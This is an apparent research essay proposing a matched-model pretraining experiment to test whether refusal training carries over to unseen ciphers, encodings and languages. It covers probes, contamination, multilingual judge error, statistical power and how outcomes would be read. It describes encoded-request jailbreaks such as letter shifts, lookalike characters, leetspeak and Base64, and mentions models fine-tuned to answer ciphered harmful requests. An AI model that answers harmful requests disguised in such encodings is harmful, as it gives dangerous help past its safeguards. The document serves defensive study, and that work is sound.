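CIFR, the benchmark of models fine-tuned to answer in cipher, keeps some ciphers and some whole cipher families out of the training data, but it tests detection of harmful requests rather than refusal. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations at the last token of a request, to flag harmful requests. The probe detected them with over 99% accuracy and also worked on ciphers and families it hadn't been trained on, with what the researchers describe as low to moderate false positive rates.

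This is encouraging because it suggests that the model represents something common to harmful requests in different ciphers. It can't show that the model would act on that representation, and these models had learned to answer the same requests that the probe flagged. Detection without refusal also sometimes occurs in low-resource languages.

The 99% may not measure how well the probe detects harm. The false positive rate comes from harmless questions, such as questions about proteins, put to models with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers did not define harmless use of the cipher-trained models, so every ciphered request in the test was harmful. A probe that flagged harmful plain text and anything in cipher would score just as well. The researchers also found that the probe remained perfectly accurate along at least 100 separate directions in the activations, and concluded that harmfulness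 occupies many dimensions. But ciphered text differs from plain text in so many ways that a probe that recognized only whether text was in cipher would probably produce the same result. Testing the probe on harmless requests in the held-out ciphers would show whether it detects harm or just the cipher.

Tülu 3 improved in parallel at refusing requests in plain English and in lookalike characters, which may be the most useful evidence so far on refusals in a real encoding. Zhang and colleagues do not mention any encoded examples in Tülu's training data. If there were none, ordinary post-training carried over to an unseen encoding.

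### Whether an earlier stage has a lasting effect

All of this evidence comes from post-training or from probes of finished models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests an earlier stage, midtraining, which comes between pretraining and post-training and uses documents instead of example answers. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini after standard pretraining, trained it on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, and then put it through an imitation of OpenAI's usual post-training.

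In conversational tests, both sets of documents improved the model's behavior by similar amounts compared with no midtraining. In agentic tests, neither set made any difference. Whenever the tests differed from the training data, additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

These documents were about AI behaviour in general, not refusals, so the result doesn't predict how well encoded refusals would work. But if the researchers had tested only the documents about well-behaved systems, they might have attributed the improvement in conversation to the good behaviour those documents described. A trial of encoded refusals in pretraining therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same encoded requests with some other kind of reply. It also needs to measure the difference after all the reinforcement learning that a released model would receive.

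## Testing whether refusals carry over to unseen forms

To find out whether pretraining on refusals in many forms teaches a general rule, researchers would have to pretrain several models that differ only in their refusal data, then test them on requests in forms missing from that data. No known study has done this, so the design here is a proposal, with controls taken from research on related problems.

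### Six matched models

| Model | Added to the pretraining corpus |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary web text |
| English | Refusals in plain English |
| Languages | Refusals in many languages |
| Encodings | Refusals in many encodings and ciphers |
| Both | Refusals in languages and in encodings, half of each |
| Harmless encodings | Encoded harmless requests with helpful answers, and no refusals |

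Every addition has the same number of tokens. The four models with refusals get the same number of refusal tokens, based on the same list of harmful requests, and the same amount of harmless dialogue in their own forms. All six models then go through the same post-training.

The most important comparison is between the Encodings and Harmless encodings models. Both are trained on encoded text, but only the Encodings model is trained on refusals of encoded requests, so a difference in refusals can't come from decoding practice alone. Comparing Encodings with English shows whether training on refusals in varied forms works better than training on refusals in English alone. This comparison slightly favours English because encoded requests are longer, so fewer fit in the same budget. That makes a better result for Encodings more convincing. If Encodings does slightly worse, the experimenter should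 repeat the comparison with equal numbers of dialogues.

The experimenter could make a seventh model with little extra compute by adding the encoded refusals to the Baseline model's post-training. This would test whether the refusals need to be in pretraining at all.

Training matched models at this scale is feasible. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared two models with the same architecture, pretraining corpus and post-training recipe, except for the method of safety training. For EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Models of about that size can read lookalike characters, but probably not Base64.

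A pilot could use much less compute. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly trained model with about a billion parameters. They trained each copy on a different kind of text, using 500 million tokens, or about 1% of the amount in the model's earlier training. They then gave all six the same post-training.

### Three distances of transfer

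Suppose the refusal data covers letter shifts of 3 and 13, lookalike characters and leetspeak. The experimenter can then use new requests to test refusal at each of three distances from the training data.

| Distance | Example of a test | What a success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New request in a seen form | A letter shift of 3 | The model has learned more than a list of requests |
| New member of a seen family | A letter shift of 7 | The model has learned something about letter shifts |
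| Held-out family | Base64 | Refusal does not depend on the families in the data |

A different letter shift is a much easier test than Base64. Shifts of 3 and 7 turn "banana" into "edqdqd" and "ihuhuh". Both keep the word's length and alternating letters, and in a full sentence they would also keep the spaces and punctuation. A model could learn to refuse text with English spacing and improbable letters, and this would carry over to every other shift. Base64 turns "banana" into "YmFuYW5h", which hides the repetition because one Base64 character can mix bits from two neighbouring letters. Refusing text that looks shifted is unlikely to carry over to Base64.

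A failure on the new shift would be more informative than a success. If a model can read a Caesar shift of 7 but refuses harmful requests only in shifts of 3 and 13, it has almost certainly learned to refuse in each of those two shifts separately.

Security researchers already use both easy and hard splits. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested attack detectors with ordinary splits, in which every type of attack appeared in both training and test data, and with splits that left out one family of attacks at a time. It used the first to measure fit and the second to measure generalization. Along with each family of attacks, it left out harmless sessions from the same machines. By the same logic, if Base64 belongs to the held-out family, the added dialogues should include no harmless Base64 requests.

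The ordinary web text will still contain some Base64. *Escalate or Close* (2026) points out that a pretrained model may already have encountered an attack family in pretraining, even if that family was left out of a detector's training. This experiment requires some exposure, because a model that can't read Base64 can't be used to test whether refusals carry over to it. The experimenter has to exclude refusals of Base64 requests, and can add the same decoding exercises to all six corpora if the models read Base64 too poorly.

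Leaving out each of five families in turn would require training five versions of the Encodings model. Choosing two very different families before training, such as byte encodings and rearranged text, and holding out both would take less compute. If a language is held out, its close relatives should be held out too, because training on Swahili and testing on the related Zulu is more like testing a new letter shift than testing Base64.

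### Contamination from the web and from translation

The Baseline model will still refuse some requests, probably in part because of chatbot transcripts on the web. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), developers of the most widely used language models train them on text filtered from Common Crawl, which has published scans of the web since 2008. An experimenter could use only scans from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That would remove most of the transcripts, but not refusals in older human writing. A program should also decode encoded strings in the corpus and search for refusals near them, so that the experimenter can remove the same documents from all six corpora.

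Test requests can also leak into training through translation. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on translated questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The model's score on the English exam rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version, but only to 68.1% after training on the Korean version.

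A standard check for memorization, which measures how accurately a model reproduces the exam's wording, failed to detect the leak. Accuracy on this check rose from 10% to 73% when Yao and colleagues trained on the English questions, but was only 2.4% after training on the Spanish ones. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) found similar leakage from Arabic when they fine-tuned finished models. Mistral's score on the English exam rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and two detection methods designed for English mostly missed the exposure.

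The experimenter should assign each underlying request to the training set or the test set before anyone translates or encodes it. Every translation, encoding and paraphrase of the request must stay in that set, along with any harmless request written to resemble it. Otherwise, a model that saw a request refused in French might refuse it in Base64 because it remembers the request. That would show some transfer between forms, but not that the model can judge a new request.

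### Judge errors in different languages

A language model will probably have to judge most of the replies, and its accuracy varies by language. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of native speakers on 79.8% of Swahili replies but only 57.0% of Amharic ones.

Judges can also do badly in languages with plenty of text. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of replies) and Telugu (15.0%), but on no more than 5% of replies in Swahili. When they disagreed, the judge had usually accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful content.

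Choosing a larger judge may not make verdicts more consistent across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) compared five models' verdicts across 25 languages. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it.

These errors can hide a real effect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also labelled. Here, sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The reported attack success rate is then

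reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose refusal data cuts the true rate from 20% to 10%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would measure a drop from 22% to 13.5%. If the same judge had only 70% sensitivity and 85% specificity in Amharic, it would measure a drop from 26% to 20.5% there. The data would then seem less effective in Amharic even if it worked equally well.

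Solving the equation for the true rate corrects the error if the experimenter estimates the judge's accuracy separately for each language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same estimates for different models also needs justification. This matters here because a model that learns to decode requests before refusing them will repeat more harmful text than the Baseline model, and the judge may wrongly flag that text.

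The judge should read replies in their original language. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found in preliminary tests that judgements were more accurate without translation into English. But a program can decode most encoded replies exactly before the judge sees them.

### Testing before and after post-training

The experimenter should test each model before post-training, after training on example answers, after preference training or reinforcement learning, and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The first test shows what the model learned from pretraining alone. Li and colleagues ran this test and found that models trained on safety reflections were already safer than the standard model.

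Some benefits of training on safety text appear only after further training, so a test straight after the model learns from example answers can miss them. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers, and another on ordinary web text. After learning from example answers, the two copies refused harmful requests about as often as each other. The same preference training for helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also reduced refusals, by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 in the safety-text copy.

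The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so some of the refusal it retained was indiscriminate. A classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

The share of safety text also mattered. Across three starting points, the same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when they equaled 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. The 3.0-point result varied so much between repeats that it could have been chance, but a smaller dose at the earliest starting point had a clear effect at about 0.1%. A pilot should probably try refusal shares of both 0.1% and 1%. It should also vary where the refusal text appears in training, because most of the benefit disappeared when web text followed the safety text.

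In the main comparison, all safety examples in post-training should be in plain English. If post-training included refusals in Base64, every model could learn them at that stage, and it would be hard to tell what pretraining contributed. A second comparison could add refusals in many forms to every model's post-training, as a developer might before release.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose the Harmless encodings model answers 20% of the requests it understands harmfully, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 10%. A two-sided 5% level means that, if there were no real difference, the test would wrongly report one in 5% of experiments. Power of 80% means that it would detect a real fall of this size in 80% of them. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also offers, gives the number of understood requests for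 each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

If the models understand only 40% of requests in a form, each model must be tested on 196 / 0.4 = 490 requests to get 196 that it understands. With 100 understood requests per model, the test would detect the fall only about half the time.

Ideally, a comparison of two models' refusals would use only requests that both understand. If each model were instead scored on all the requests it understands, the model that understands more would also be scored on harder requests. To check whether a model understands a request, the experimenter can ask it to decode a harmless counterpart written in the same form.

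Several features of the experiment change the basic figure. Each row changes one thing.

| Assumption | Understood requests per model |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 196 |
| Both models answer the same requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between results | 102 |
| Five versions of each request, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions | 588 |
| Correction for comparing all 15 pairs of the six models | 356 |
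| The less accurate Amharic judge | About 920 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired results and for groups of related questions. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and pairing removes much of that variation by giving both models the same requests. Five paraphrases of one request provide less information than five separate requests, so 588 versions of about 118 requests are only as useful as 196 independent ones.

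The experimenter needs to correct for 15 comparisons if they look for any difference among the six models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found that claims about which of six models ranked higher held up only after accounting for both pairing and multiple comparisons. The experimenter can avoid the larger sample by naming one main comparison in advance, presumably Encodings against Harmless encodings in a held-out family.

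Testers also need several answers from each model to each request. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one in five prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible harm score across ten attempts. Repeating a request improves the estimate for that request, but it isn't a substitute for testing new requests.

### Repeated training runs

Testing one trained model on more requests measures its behavior more precisely, but it can't show whether a second model trained on the same corpus would behave the same way.

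Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their random starting values and data order. All of them predicted the pretraining data about equally well. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a geometry task with cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world, and tested them on questions that mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the models that failed had learned the training task as well as those that succeeded. The pretraining run usually affected this accuracy much more than the fine-tuning run did.

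This task was artificial, but like a held-out family, it tested combinations the models never saw during fine-tuning. Ordinary language abilities may be more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of real language models and found mostly consistent results, with a few outliers. Nobody knows which pattern refusals in unseen forms would follow. The repeated runs by Lu and colleagues don't answer this question, because their main experiment repeated only post-training and evaluation.

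Suppose attack success varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With one run per corpus, the difference between two models has a standard error of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points, even with unlimited test requests, so a ten-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Three runs per corpus would detect a real ten-point improvement slightly less than half the time, and five would detect it about 79% of the time.

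Pretraining five times on each of six corpora would take 30 runs. Repeating only the main comparison would take fewer runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this for the configuration its conclusions relied on most. Its main gain was between 1.7 and 1.9 points in all three runs, but a small effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Pretraining five times each on Encodings and Harmless encodings, and once on each of the other four corpora, would take 14 runs. Any conclusion about whether English refusals work just as well would then be tentative.

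### What each outcome would mean

The table compares the Encodings model with the Harmless encodings model. The results are for a held-out family after post-training unless marked otherwise. R is the refusal rate for harmful requests that the model understands, and C is the comprehension rate.

| Outcome | R | Refusal of harmless requests | C | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real transfer | Higher | Similar | Similar | The model refuses harm in a form it never saw refused |
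| General refusal of unfamiliar text | Higher | Higher by about as much | Similar | The model reacts to how the request looks |
| Memorized forms | Higher only in seen forms | Similar | Similar | The model learned a separate habit for each form |
| Transfer within families | Higher only in seen families, including new members | Similar | Similar | The model learned a rule for each family |
| Lost comprehension | Similar | Similar | Lower | Attack success falls because the model reads less |
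| Added comprehension | Similar | Similar | Higher | The refusals taught decoding but not refusal |
| Temporary transfer | Higher only before post-training | Similar | Similar | The benefit did not survive post-training |

If the test measured only attack success, a model that no longer understood a form, or that refused harmless requests too, would look safer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers may make a system resilient by training it to recognize the features of an attack and reject even harmless prompts that share them. The harmless requests in the held-out family would reveal this. Some of them should be in plain English but placed in the template that announces an encoding, because Zhang and colleagues found that the template alone can cause refusals.

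Results will probably be mixed. If the refusal rate rises by 30 percentage points for harmful requests and by 10 for harmless ones, the model has become better at telling them apart, but also more likely to refuse a request just because its form is unfamiliar. The experimenter should decide before training how much extra over-refusal to accept.

Even if refusals did transfer to the held-out family, the variety of forms in training might not be the cause. If the English model did equally well there, plain English refusals would be enough, and developers would not need to encode them. If Encodings did no better than Harmless encodings, the confidence interval would show how large a benefit the experiment could have missed. A larger model might also transfer refusals where a small one fails, so a negative result at one billion parameters would not rule out the method for frontier models.
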